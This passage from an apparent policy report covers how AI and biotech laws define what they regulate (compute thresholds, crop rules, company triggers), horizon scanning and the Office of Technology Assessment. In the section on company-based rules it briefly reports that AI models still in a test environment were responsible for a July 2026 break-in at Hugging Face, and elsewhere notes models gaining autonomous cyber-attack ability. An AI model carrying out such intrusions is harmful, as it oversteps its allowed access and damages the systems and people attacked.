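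Compute thresholds miss some dangerous models. A model that designs proteins may need far less compute than a chatbot, which is presumably why the American order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data. The EU has no such provision. Under its guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose only if it can generate language, images or video, so a model that only designed proteins would normally fall outside these rules however much compute went into it.

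The number also ages. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10^26 operations to train, and suppose efficiency triples every year, so that developers need a third as many operations each year to get the same ability. After three years they need

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations,

which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds.

The tripling is an assumption, but it is close to a published estimate. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, calculated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Their estimate changes the example as follows:

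| Rate of improvement | Operations needed after three years | Time until the ability needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 47 months |
| Halving every 8 months (central estimate) | 4.4 × 10^24 | 27 months |
| Tripling every year | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| Halving every 5 months | 6.8 × 10^23 | 17 months |

On the central estimate, a threshold set at a tenth of the dangerous level stops catching dangerous systems after a little over two years. Epoch's data ended in 2023, and progress may well have been faster since.

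Meanwhile, the largest models keep growing. Epoch estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. At a fourfold rate, a company that trained its best model with 10^25 operations would use 6.4 × 10^26 three years later. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models, while small models with the dangerous abilities of last year's large ones fall below it.

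This makes it hard to say whether a government should raise or lower the number. If the law is meant to identify the most advanced models, the threshold should go up, by a factor of 64 in this example. If it is meant to catch a particular dangerous ability, the threshold should come down by a factor of 27. The answer probably differs between harms, because an older model that can find software flaws matters less once engineers have patched those flaws, while instructions for making a virus remain dangerous for as long as the virus does.

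The EU chose the relative version. The European Commission said in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that it might update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the other criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although the rules would become enforceable in August and tens of models were about to cross the threshold (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory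 threshold a looming test*, 2026). In late July, the Act still set the threshold at 10^25.

Raising the threshold while neglecting the other criteria would be a mistake. As the threshold rises, more small but capable models will fall below it, and the Commission will more often need its power to designate them.

### How the EU's technology-neutral draft had to change

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it said its definition of AI should be as technology-neutral and future-proof as possible. The draft sorted AI systems by what people would use them for, not by counting operations. Using AI to rank job applicants was high-risk, for instance, so a company selling such a system would have to meet strict requirements, whatever kind of software it used.

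This was a purpose trigger, which was sensible for systems with one purpose. But a large language model can rank job applicants, write a poem or help with a cyber-attack, and its developer need not intend any particular use. If the duties depend on the intended purpose, the developer can avoid most of them by not designing the model for a specific purpose. The company that builds a recruitment product on the model would carry the duties instead, although it may know little about how the model works and cannot retrain it.

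ChatGPT appeared while the draft AI Act was still going through the legislature. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models. The final Act regulates systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, using compute as a proxy to identify the most capable models.

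The 2021 EU draft avoided tying its duties to a technique, but it assumed that companies sell each software product for a specific purpose, so a system with no stated purpose escaped the strict duties. That flaw is too specific to prove that technology-neutral law cannot work, though the draft is sometimes cited as proof. The chemical treaty also relies on purpose and has lasted much better, partly because it bans everything that lacks a permitted purpose.

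To avoid another rewrite, the legislators let the Commission change the threshold, and add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, which the Commission adopts by itself and which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 requires the Commission to act when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. However, the Commission cannot use this power to extend the chapter beyond general-purpose models, even if the next dangerous kind of AI is something else. The legislators did not reopen these provisions when they amended the Act in 2026. According to the National Law Review, they delayed several other duties but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule.

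### Technique or trait: the case of crops

Genetically modified crops allow an unusually clear comparison because the EU and Canada have regulated much the same plants for about three decades with different triggers. The EU's trigger is the technique used: its main directive, from 2001, covers organisms genetically altered in ways that do not occur naturally, but exempts some older methods, such as using chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations. Canadian regulators look at whether a plant has a new trait that could affect the environment, whatever method the breeder used.

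Canola that tolerates a certain family of weedkillers shows the difference between regulating a plant's traits and regulating how it was made. Breeders produced it with chemical mutation, not genetic engineering. Canada assessed it as a plant with a novel trait, but farmers in the EU can grow such plants without the authorisation required for genetically modified crops, because chemical mutation is exempt. If tolerance to weedkillers is a problem, because it can spread to wild relatives or encourage heavier spraying, the EU's trigger missed it.

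Gene editing then exposed problems with the EU's definition. In the 2010s, scientists began using the CRISPR technique to make small, precise genetic changes that could also have arisen by chance. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way count as genetically modified and that the exemption for older methods does not cover them. A plant with a single edited gene thus needed full authorisation, even though plants with thousands of random mutations were exempt. Inspectors also could not reliably enforce the ruling, because an edited plant can be identical to a natural one.

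In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and Council agreed on a regulation that treats many gene-edited plants much like conventional ones. They excluded plants that tolerate weedkillers from this lighter category, which adds a test of traits to a law about techniques. The regulation applies only after about two years of preparation, so growers still work under the older rules.

Canada adapted to gene editing with far less trouble than Europe. Its food and plant regulators published new guidance in 2022 and 2023 but did not need a new law. The guidance was largely a response to breeders, who had complained for years that they could not tell in advance whether officials would consider a trait "novel". European breeders had known which techniques the directive covered, but they lost that certainty when new techniques arrived.

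American laboratory safety rules are changing in the same way as the crop rules. Since the 1970s, federal guidelines have applied to research with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources. NIH (2026) has proposed replacing them with a policy for biohazards in general, including unmodified germs that cause human disease. Using recombinant DNA as the trigger made sense when gene splicing was new and frightening. But splicing has long been routine, and a natural virus can be much more dangerous than a spliced bacterium.

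### Rules that follow the company

A government can also regulate the organisation instead of the technology. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They suggested using a company's spending on AI research as the trigger. In their view, much of the danger comes from how a company works as a whole: how it secures its models, what it does with them internally, and whether anyone can stop a bad decision. Rules for individual models address these only indirectly.

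The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 supports triggers based on the company. The models responsible were still in a test environment, so a duty on the company would already have applied, while one that started at release would have come too late. Company triggers also still apply when the technology changes. If OpenAI abandoned language models for another method, a rule based on the company's size would still cover it.

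California bases its triggers on both the computing used to train a model and the developer's revenue. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must meet basic duties, such as publishing certain information about it. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue test spares small firms, but revenue is a poor guide to what a laboratory can do. Safe Superintelligence, which one of OpenAI's founders started in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Research spending would be a better measure for such companies.

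Banking has used size triggers for longer, and its record is not entirely reassuring. In 2018 the US Congress raised the main threshold for stricter federal supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, was not subject to the toughest rules. When it collapsed in March 2023, the government protected all its depositors because it considered the danger to other banks serious enough to justify doing so.

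A company trigger helps with technologies outside AI only if the same large companies develop them. It would miss, for example, a professor and four students with a cheap way to build viruses. Regulators could lower the threshold far enough to cover such a group, but it would then also cover nearly every laboratory in the country.

### Matching the trigger to the penalty

How clear a rule needs to be depends on what happens to the people who fall under it. A biologist who could lose five years of funding deserves to know beforehand which experiments are forbidden. Nobody suffers much if officials read a paper about a new technique that turns out to be harmless.

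That makes the wording fairly easy to write for an institute without powers. Ministers could let its staff take a first look at "any technology that could plausibly cause mass casualties and that no other public body is examining". This would be far too vague to define a criminal offence, but it is good enough for permission to spend £1 million a year, because the budget limits how much the work can grow.

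Where a rule carries penalties, the chemical treaty is the best model. It defines its ban broadly, by purpose, and uses lists for the routine duties, so an outdated list weakens inspections without making a new weapon legal. An AI law could similarly make developers responsible for serious harms from any system and use compute or research spending to decide who must file reports. It would still need a more careful definition of harm than the July 2026 policy has, and probably a way for developers to get a ruling before they start.

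The lists and numbers also need someone to keep them current. California's technology department must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The White House has to review its biology policy at least every four years. That may be often enough for a definition based on outcomes, but four years would be far too long for a compute threshold. If efficiency tripled every year, the operations needed for a given ability would fall 81-fold by the next review.

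## Spotting the next technology early

Officials can update a definition, or order a first look at something new, only after someone has noticed a change. Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Most people who do this ask well-informed people what they expect, then debate the answers until the list is short enough for officials to read.

### How a scan works

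*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) describes each step of a scan run in 2016. Twenty-seven people from universities, companies, security and policy asked colleagues for suggestions, then each wrote short summaries of two to five developments. The organisers sent them an example to show how specific a summary should be. "Regulation of bioengineering" would be too broad, because everyone has heard of it and nobody could act on it, while a single conference would be too narrow. People who run other scans also search papers, patents and funding records.

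The organisers merged duplicates, which left 70 items, and removed the proposers' names. Everyone then gave each item a score from 1 to 1000 that combined plausibility, novelty and likely effect on society over about 20 years. They also noted whether they had heard of it before, as a quick check on novelty.

Some people give generous scores and others harsh ones, so the organisers converted every score into a Z-score:

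Z = (score − that person's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of that person's scores

The standard deviation measures how widely a person's scores vary. An item with a Z-score of 1 is one standard deviation above that person's average, however generously they score. The organisers averaged the Z-scores across the panel and kept 34 items, about half.

Each participant then researched three or four of these items, generally ones they had not proposed and that were outside their specialism. The panel met in Cambridge, discussed every item, scored them all again in private and ended with a list of 20. Private scoring helps because a junior scientist may not want to contradict a famous one aloud.

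The World Health Organization (WHO) used much the same method for a scan of global public health, but held the discussion online because of COVID-19. According to WHO's *Emerging trends and technologies* (2022), 29 experts proposed 68 items, which the organisers merged into 58. Two rounds of scoring cut these to 27 and then 15. Only 16 of the 29 experts took part in the final round.

The last step should be to give the list to someone who is required to respond to it. Wintle and colleagues called their scan only a first step and hoped agencies would work out how to respond, but no agency was required to do so.

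### How averaging can bury a warning

Suppose five experts, A to E, score four invented items from 1 to 100, and only the top two go forward for discussion.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | Average score | Average Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm robots | 70 | 65 | 60 | 70 | 65 | 66 | 0.46 |
| Wearable blood sensors | 60 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 60 | 63 | 0.29 |
| Laboratory-grown leather | 50 | 45 | 55 | 50 | 55 | 51 | −0.36 |
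| A cheap kit for building viruses | 95 | 95 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 48 | −0.39 |

Two of the five experts, A and B, think the virus kit matters more than anything else on the list, but it comes last, so the panel never discusses it. A and B may know of an experiment that the others have not heard about. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* converted scores to ranks before averaging them, but in this example that would lift the virus kit only to third place, still too low to be discussed.

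Part of the trouble is that the scale stops at 100, so A cannot say that the kit might do a thousand times as much damage as a farm robot. Suppose instead that the experts estimated deaths. A and B believe there is a 10 per cent chance that the kit will kill a million people, and the other three see no chance of it. The average is then

(0.1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 × 1,000,000 = 40,000 deaths.

The virus kit would rank far above leather on this measure, so averaging works better when experts estimate harm than when they assign scores.

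Wintle and colleagues partly addressed this problem by letting anyone on the panel ask to keep a low-scoring item before it was dropped, and two items survived this way. Organisers could also keep any item with widely differing scores. In the example, the gap between the highest and lowest score is 80 for the virus kit and 10 for everything else. A few enthusiasts could use such a rule to keep a weak idea on the list, but the panel would lose only a little discussion time.

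### Who scans, and for whom

Britain's main scanning team works in the Government Office for Science, which advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its staff combine desk research with information from other departments, industry and universities, then write rapid assessments of whatever looks important, as the office explained in techUK's *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025). They are building a web application where civil servants can look up the results, according to the office's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies*.

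The office counts the release of ChatGPT as a "technology surprise", which it defines to include the rapid adoption of an existing technology. OpenAI had sold access to similar models since 2020, but in November 2022 it let anyone use one through a simple web page. Someone who read only research papers could have known a great deal about language models and still missed this.

Singapore's Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme is closer to the security services. Its office was part of the National Security Coordination Secretariat, under the Prime Minister, when Interface's *Government Foresight* (2013) published an interview with the office's director. According to The Glass Room's *The Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS)*, the programme began in 2004 with advice from John Poindexter, a former US national security adviser who had failed to win approval for a vast American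 data-collection system. The programme gives agencies a shared software platform, and Ng (2013) lists coping with information overload and analysts' biases among its purposes.

That secretariat's budget gives a rough upper limit on the programme's cost. Singapore's Ministry of Finance (2025) estimated that the secretariat would spend S$25.9 million (roughly US$20 million) in the 2025 financial year and have 39 permanent staff. Staff accounted for S$7.5 million of the estimate, and products and services for most of the rest. The secretariat also coordinates national security policy, so scanning presumably costs much less than the total.

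The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, relies more on software. Its analysts use text mining to find clusters of terms that have suddenly become more common in scientific papers, and they report to the Commission's policy departments. These searches cover far more than a panel could read. But somebody has to choose the keywords, as *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* points out, and a very new idea may not have one yet. Experts can still describe such an idea, and they may know of work that isn't online.

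The World Health Organization (WHO) has a foresight team that serves its member states. According to CSER, a research centre at Cambridge University, WHO also organised a scan of life sciences research that people might misuse, and the scan identified 15 priorities for the next two decades. The Canadian government paid for a later scan of public health. WHO can recommend that governments act on these findings, but it cannot require them to.

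### How often scanners are right

The best-known check on a scan's accuracy comes from conservation. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) examined how each of the 15 topics from their first global scan in 2009 had developed in the scientific literature and the news.

| Effect after about ten years | Number of topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread | 5 |
| Moderate | 6 |
| Low | 1 |
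| Topic had not emerged | 3 |

The panel was right roughly a third of the time if only widespread effects count as a hit, and 73 per cent of the time if moderate effects count too.

Even the lower figure deserves caution. The reviewers were partly assessing their own work. They also listed synthetic meat among the widespread successes, although meat grown from animal cells did not go on sale anywhere until 2020, so publicity seems to have strongly influenced their ratings. A panel can also improve its score by choosing developments that are already under way. WHO asked for novelty, but its list included telemedicine and vaccine distribution, which were already well known in the middle of a pandemic.

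The larger gap is that Sutherland and colleagues checked what was on the list, not what the panel had left off. Weather forecasters have a measure that includes both kinds of error:

success index = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses)

With 11 hits and four false alarms, the index is 73 per cent if the panel missed nothing. If it missed 11 equally important developments, the index falls to 42 per cent. Nobody has a complete list of the developments the panel should have spotted, so the true figure can't be calculated.

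*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports a similar hit rate in health, where a review of one long-term exercise found that experts had been right about 14 of 18 issues. It also cites evidence that structured groups can outperform prediction markets, along with the criticism that a formal procedure makes people too confident in what are still opinions.

In 2011 IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, started a programme called FUSE to develop software that could find emerging fields in papers and patents. Richard Klavans, Kevin Boyack and Dewey Murdick later used FUSE's accuracy targets to test their own method in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (2020). They sorted scientific papers into small research communities and predicted which ones would grow exceptionally fast over the next three years. Because they made a forecast for every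 community, they could count both the booms they missed and the ones they wrongly predicted. Their method beat the targets in six of nine major fields.

This evidence is stronger than the conservation review's, but it concerns an easier problem. Software can find a community only after it has started publishing, so it would miss a company that keeps its work secret. A field can also grow rapidly without being dangerous.

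### What forecasting bots can take over

AI systems have recently become about as good as professional forecasters at answering forecasting questions, a related task. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives both groups the same questions and compares the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. By summer the gap was 0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time.

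Choosing good bots still mattered, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. Individual professionals took the top four places.

The questions differed from those a scanner faces. Metaculus's example of a typical question from the spring round was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Someone had already chosen that question, and its answer would be known within months, whereas a scanner has to think of the question and may wait ten years for the answer.

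The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several systems as statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, though the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets. The critique *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Forecasters assessing a new laboratory technique would not have a market price to copy.

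AI systems can still do much of the work. *Automating Horizon Scanning using Artificial intelligence (AI)* describes how the Government Office for Science already uses language software to flag phrases for its human scanners. Current systems could probably also merge duplicate items and track each one once people have turned it into questions with dates. For example, a unit could ask them every week how likely it is that any laboratory will assemble a certain virus for less than $1,000 by the end of 2027, and investigate when the probability jumps.

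The speed would be valuable in itself. Wintle and colleagues held their workshop in November 2016 and published the results a year later. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a delay of that length would span ten years of progress at the old pace. These tournaments do not test whether bots are also good at choosing the questions, so for now a unit should keep a panel of people for that.

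### Warnings that nobody has to answer

A correct warning achieves little if no official is required to act on it. This is the most common failure in scanning, and there is already an example from AI. IFP, an American think tank, says the US government had more than a year's warning that models were close to carrying out large cyber-attacks by themselves. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained that ability in 2026, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. IFP mainly blames a lack of expert staff and money, but more staff would not have been enough if nobody had to act on their findings.

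Britain had a similar problem with a scanning programme it launched in 2013. A committee of MPs called it an "echo chamber" for government views and complained that no minister clearly oversaw it (UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014)). The committee's chair told Chambers (2014), in *Select committee attacks ‘flawed’ horizon-scanning programme*, that the new bodies consisted entirely of civil servants. Oliver Letwin, the minister concerned, had promised to "pack up and go home" if the programme failed. SOIF's *Will the UK Government’s new Horizon Scanning programme work?* noted that he might leave office in little over a year anyway.

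Unlike the scanners, the MPs could expect a reply. By convention, British ministers respond to a select committee's report within about two months, and the government's response to this one came out in July 2014 (UK Parliament's *Government horizon scanning, government response* (2014)). Some bodies have a legal right to a reply. When the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary has 90 days to accept it, accept part of it or refuse, with reasons. Welsh public bodies must follow their Future Generations Commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to, and must publish their response.

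Singapore instead makes scenario planning part of the government's yearly planning and spending cycle, according to Ng, so officials consider possible futures while they can still reallocate money. This is probably harder to ignore than a letter, but it also ties the response to the yearly budget schedule.

Requiring ministers to reply to a scanning unit's warnings works only if there are few warnings. A minister who must answer 20 a year will probably send polite replies and do little else, and the record of scanning in conservation suggests that several of the predicted problems will not occur. Three a year would be more manageable, especially if the minister stated in each reply what event would make the government act, such as a first successful experiment. Scientists sometimes respond without being required to, as those working towards mirror life did after a warning in 2024, but a scanning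 unit cannot count on that.

### How the AI institutes watch for change

The UK institute has tried to minimise surprise mostly by testing models, and the government planned for it to pass what it learned to a risk team in the same department. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By September 2026, the figure the minister gave Parliament was five months.

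The revision makes a large difference to planning, because over two years tasks become 8 times as long if their length doubles every eight months and 28 times as long if it doubles every five. Officials who know the trend can estimate when a model will manage an attack that takes a skilled person a week, and start repairing systems before then, but they can do this only for abilities that somebody has thought to measure.

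IFP proposes more continuous monitoring in the United States. Under its plan, the US institute would regularly test open and closed models from home and abroad, read the transcripts to see whether a low score reflected a real limit or a faulty question, and work with the intelligence agencies on how other countries use AI. IFP puts the cost of this monitoring at $13.7 million a year, within a total budget of $84 million. The institute currently has about $15 million in total, including a temporary government loan. A version of the plan with a total budget of $26 million would cover the core tests but leave little capacity to guide what the intelligence agencies collect.

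Even the full plan would cover only AI. Adding a broad scan would be cheap by comparison. If 27 experts each gave five days at £500 a day, their time would cost £67,500. The earlier example set aside £1 million a year for first looks at unfamiliar technologies, so more than £930,000 would remain for checking whether the items on the experts' list were real.

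## Assessing an unfamiliar technology: the Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Once an item is on a scanner's list, someone has to assess whether it is real and what it could do. The US Congress created its own agency for this in 1972, the Office of Technology Assessment, which operated from 1974 until Congress ended its funding in 1995. Its subjects included coal slurry, contact lenses, anti-satellite weapons, infertility and the finances of drug companies, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*. Its record is probably the best evidence of whether one small body can assess almost any technology.

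### A small staff with a wide remit

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the law required the Office to give Congress "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology and did not limit the Office to particular technologies. Members of Congress wanted independent advice because most of their experts came from the government agencies asking them for money. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money".

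The law also forbade the Office to run laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, so its staff could only gather other people's measurements, judge their quality and point out what was missing. Staff at an AI safety institute can run a model themselves and see what it does.

Congress gave the Office $2 million in 1974 and $21.3 million in 1995 ($33.4 million in 2019 prices). It capped staff employees at 130 from 1978 and at 143 from 1985. The Office worked around this limit by using temporary staff and contractors. *The Assessment Process*, an Office publication, put its total staff at about 200, two-thirds of them researchers. About 40 per cent of the researchers held temporary posts and had come to work on a particular study, so the Office could hire specialists for one subject and replace them when the subject changed. By the Office's own count, nearly 5,000 outsiders a year also served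 on its panels or attended its workshops.

With these people, the office produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. In its mature years it published 20 to 30 reports a year, and each project cost around half a million dollars.

### From a request to a report

The chair of any congressional committee could ask the Office of Technology Assessment for a study, either on their own behalf or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The Office's governing board could also request one, as could its director after consulting the board. According to the Office, most requests came jointly from a committee's chair and senior minority member.

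The staff checked whether they had the resources, whether they could provide useful information, and whether interest was broad and bipartisan. The director then took a proposal to the Technology Assessment Board, which decided whether to go ahead. The board had six senators and six representatives, and its chair alternated between the two chambers. Each party held half the seats, so neither could push a study through alone, even when it controlled Congress.

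Next, the staff assembled an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. The staff wanted the panel's members to disagree and did not seek a consensus. Contractors analysed data and wrote case studies. In the early years they also wrote many of the reports, but congressional staff found these too technical, according to Peter Blair, a former assistant director of the Office, in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*. The Office's own staff later did most of the writing.

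Staff and outside experts reviewed the finished draft, and the board then had to authorise its release. The committee received the full report, every member of Congress received a summary, and the public could buy a copy.

In its reports, the Office set out several courses of action and their likely consequences but did not recommend one. Its first assessment did include recommendations, which Blair thinks the Office soon saw as a mistake. Choosing between options depends on values as well as technical facts, and engineers have no special authority on values. One leading congressman complained that he needed "clear strategic advice" instead of a list. But a board split evenly between the parties would probably not have kept releasing recommendations on how its members should vote.

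### Missile defence: assessing weapons that did not exist

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. The Office hired the physicist Ashton Carter to write a background paper, *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984). He had full access to classified studies, but the weapons were still "only paper concepts", so he looked for properties that were likely to hold whatever design the engineers chose.

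One such property was how long a missile's engines burn. Beam weapons in space would have to hit a missile during that time, while it was easy to see and still carried all its warheads. The largest Soviet missile burned for about five minutes. Studies for the Defense Department showed that a missile carrying a quarter less payload than a comparable American one could burn out in under a minute, while still inside the atmosphere, where some beams cannot reach. The Soviet Union could therefore cut the time available for shooting by at least four-fifths without knowing which beam the Americans would choose.

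Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis" of national policy. He did not rule out a less-than-perfect defence, and gave arguments for and against six goals it might serve, such as protecting American missiles in their silos.

The Pentagon and the White House objected strongly to Carter's paper. In *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Warner (1984) suggested that politics was influencing the Office and reported that Senator Orrin Hatch had asked the Senate Ethics Committee to review its operations. The Office's director asked three analysts to examine Carter's paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage replied that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. The Office had less protection than usual against such criticism because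 Carter's paper had not gone through an advisory panel.

A more balanced assessment followed in 1985, and in December of that year Congress ordered another study by law. Its panel included executives from Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, scientists from three nuclear weapons laboratories, and David Parnas, a computer scientist who had publicly argued that nobody could make the software trustworthy. By then, officials had proposed a specific first phase. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) found that, on optimistic assumptions, this first-phase system might be ready between 1995 and 2000. It might then destroy anywhere from a few attacking Soviet warheads to "a modest fraction" of them.

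Officials argued that even a modest defence could be useful if it chose which targets to save. The Office illustrated their idea with 2,000 warheads attacking 1,000 targets: one warhead aimed at each of 500 targets, and three at each of the other 500. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it assigns them at random, half the warheads get through, and the expected number of targets saved is

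500 × ½ + 500 × (½)³ ≈ 312.

If the defense first protects the 500 targets facing one warhead each, it saves them all and has 500 interceptors left, enough to save another 166. The same interceptors now save 666 targets. But this works only if the sensors can tell warheads from decoys, and nobody had yet shown that they could.

The Office was harsher about the software. It saw a significant probability that the system would suffer a "catastrophic failure", meaning a loss of at least 90 per cent of performance, the first time anyone used it in a real war. Large systems such as the telephone network had become dependable only after long use and many repairs, and nobody could rehearse a nuclear war realistically. The report also gave the officials' reply that they could test the software adequately and that the military had deployed earlier systems without complete testing. The Heritage Foundation's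 *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* listed the Office's view among the critics' "incorrect assertions".

Congress received a classified version of the report in August 1987. The Office then spent months negotiating with the Defense Department over what it could publish. The public version appeared in May 1988, 29 months after the request, without the last three chapters, which dealt with countermeasures.

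According to The New Atlantis, the report gave Democrats arguments for scaling back the programme. Senator Jesse Helms called the Office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted", so having a broad panel had not protected it from charges of bias. Nobody built the first-phase system, but the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 removed much of the reason for building it, so this does not prove the Office right.

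### Lie detectors: a study that reached the statute book

In February 1983 the chair and senior minority member of a House committee asked the Office whether polygraphs, or lie detectors, work. The Reagan administration was planning to use them much more widely on government employees with access to secrets. The Office published its answer, *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*, nine months later.

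*Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) describes how staff at the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed published research and surveyed federal agencies, but ran no experiments. Across the 24 relevant studies that met minimum scientific standards, examiners correctly identified between about 35 and 100 per cent of guilty people. The Office concluded that no single figure could describe the polygraph's accuracy, because it depends on the examiner, the questions and the purpose of the test. In investigations of particular crimes, examiners did better than chance but made many errors. The Office found only four studies directly relevant to screening employees, and all had serious flaws.

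Screening also has a problem that a slightly better machine would not solve. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is leaking secrets and the test is right 99 per cent of the time. Examiners will probably catch the leaker, but they will also wrongly accuse about

999 × 0.01 ≈ 10 people.

Only about one in 11 of the people they accuse is guilty.

In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which stopped most private employers from using lie detectors. The New Atlantis says Congress based the law "in no small part" on the Office's findings. As direct evidence of a connection, one senator quoted the Office's conclusion about screening. That senator had introduced an earlier bill with Hatch, the Office's critic over missile defence. The Senate passed its version by 69 votes to 27 (CIA, *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation*, 1988). The law eliminated 85 per cent of the tests then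 given, according to Cross (*Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, 1989).

But the Act exempts federal, state and local governments, as Samuel Merritt University's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* notes, even though the committee had asked about government testing. Congress had accepted the evidence against screening for most private employees but had not applied it to government employees. The Congressional Research Service (2007) was still discussing whether the Department of Energy should screen its staff with polygraphs.

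### Slowness, bias and neglected ethics

Both supporters and opponents complained that the Office was too slow. Full assessments took 18 months on average, according to *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020). Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, said that too many of them arrived well after the decisions they were meant to inform.

Blair accepts that timing was a problem, but he says the staff were useful between reports. When Congress was debating clean air law in the late 1980s, the staff worked out for both parties how particular provisions would affect a given state. They could do this quickly because they had already finished the main assessment. The polygraph study shows that the Office could also work faster when a committee asked a narrow question.

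Starting studies earlier would also have helped, but the committees did not always want this. Russell Peterson, the second director, drew up a list of long-term priorities with advice from more than 5,000 outsiders. Committee chairs on the board objected because work on these priorities would compete with the studies they wanted immediately. The Office still did some anticipatory work. It studied electricity deregulation partly because it expected trouble in the industry, and found that competition was technically workable if Congress introduced it carefully.

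Relying on requests is a serious weakness in a body meant to deal with unfamiliar technologies. Even if its remit covers everything, its customers will mostly ask about things they have already heard of. OTA's director could propose studies, but these used the same staff and money as the studies that committees requested. A small budget reserved for the director's own choices would have made early work easier to defend.

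The charge of bias was strongest in the Office's first years. Some board members had placed their own aides on its staff, and in 1977 a Republican resigned from the board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation". Peterson ended this system of appointments. Later complaints centred on missile defence, but Blair insists that the Office's findings were technical. Blair worked there and is not a neutral witness, but Charles Grassley, a Republican on the board, also called the Office "one of the few truly neutral sources of information". The board's even split between the parties reduced suspicion of bias but could not remove all of it, because Democrats dominated Congress for most of the Office's life and chaired most of the committees that requested studies.

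Richard Sclove, in a report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, argued that the Office dealt inconsistently with ethical and social effects and brought in too few ordinary citizens. According to the Congressional Research Service, he also thought the Office's claim to objectivity hid the value judgements it made in deciding what to study. Former staff disagreed. One called the process "nothing if not participatory", although another admitted that organised groups did not always provide balanced participation.

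The polygraph study largely supports Sclove. The Office left out privacy, ethics and constitutional rights because the committee asked it to. This made the study quicker to complete and harder to attack, but a reader of that study alone might have thought a more accurate lie detector would settle the matter.

### Successors in Washington and Europe

After the Office closed, Congress gradually passed some of its work to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes. In 2001 Congress ordered a trial assessment, due by June 2002. GAO published the result, on using biometrics at borders, in November 2002. Between 2002 and April 2020 GAO produced 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year.

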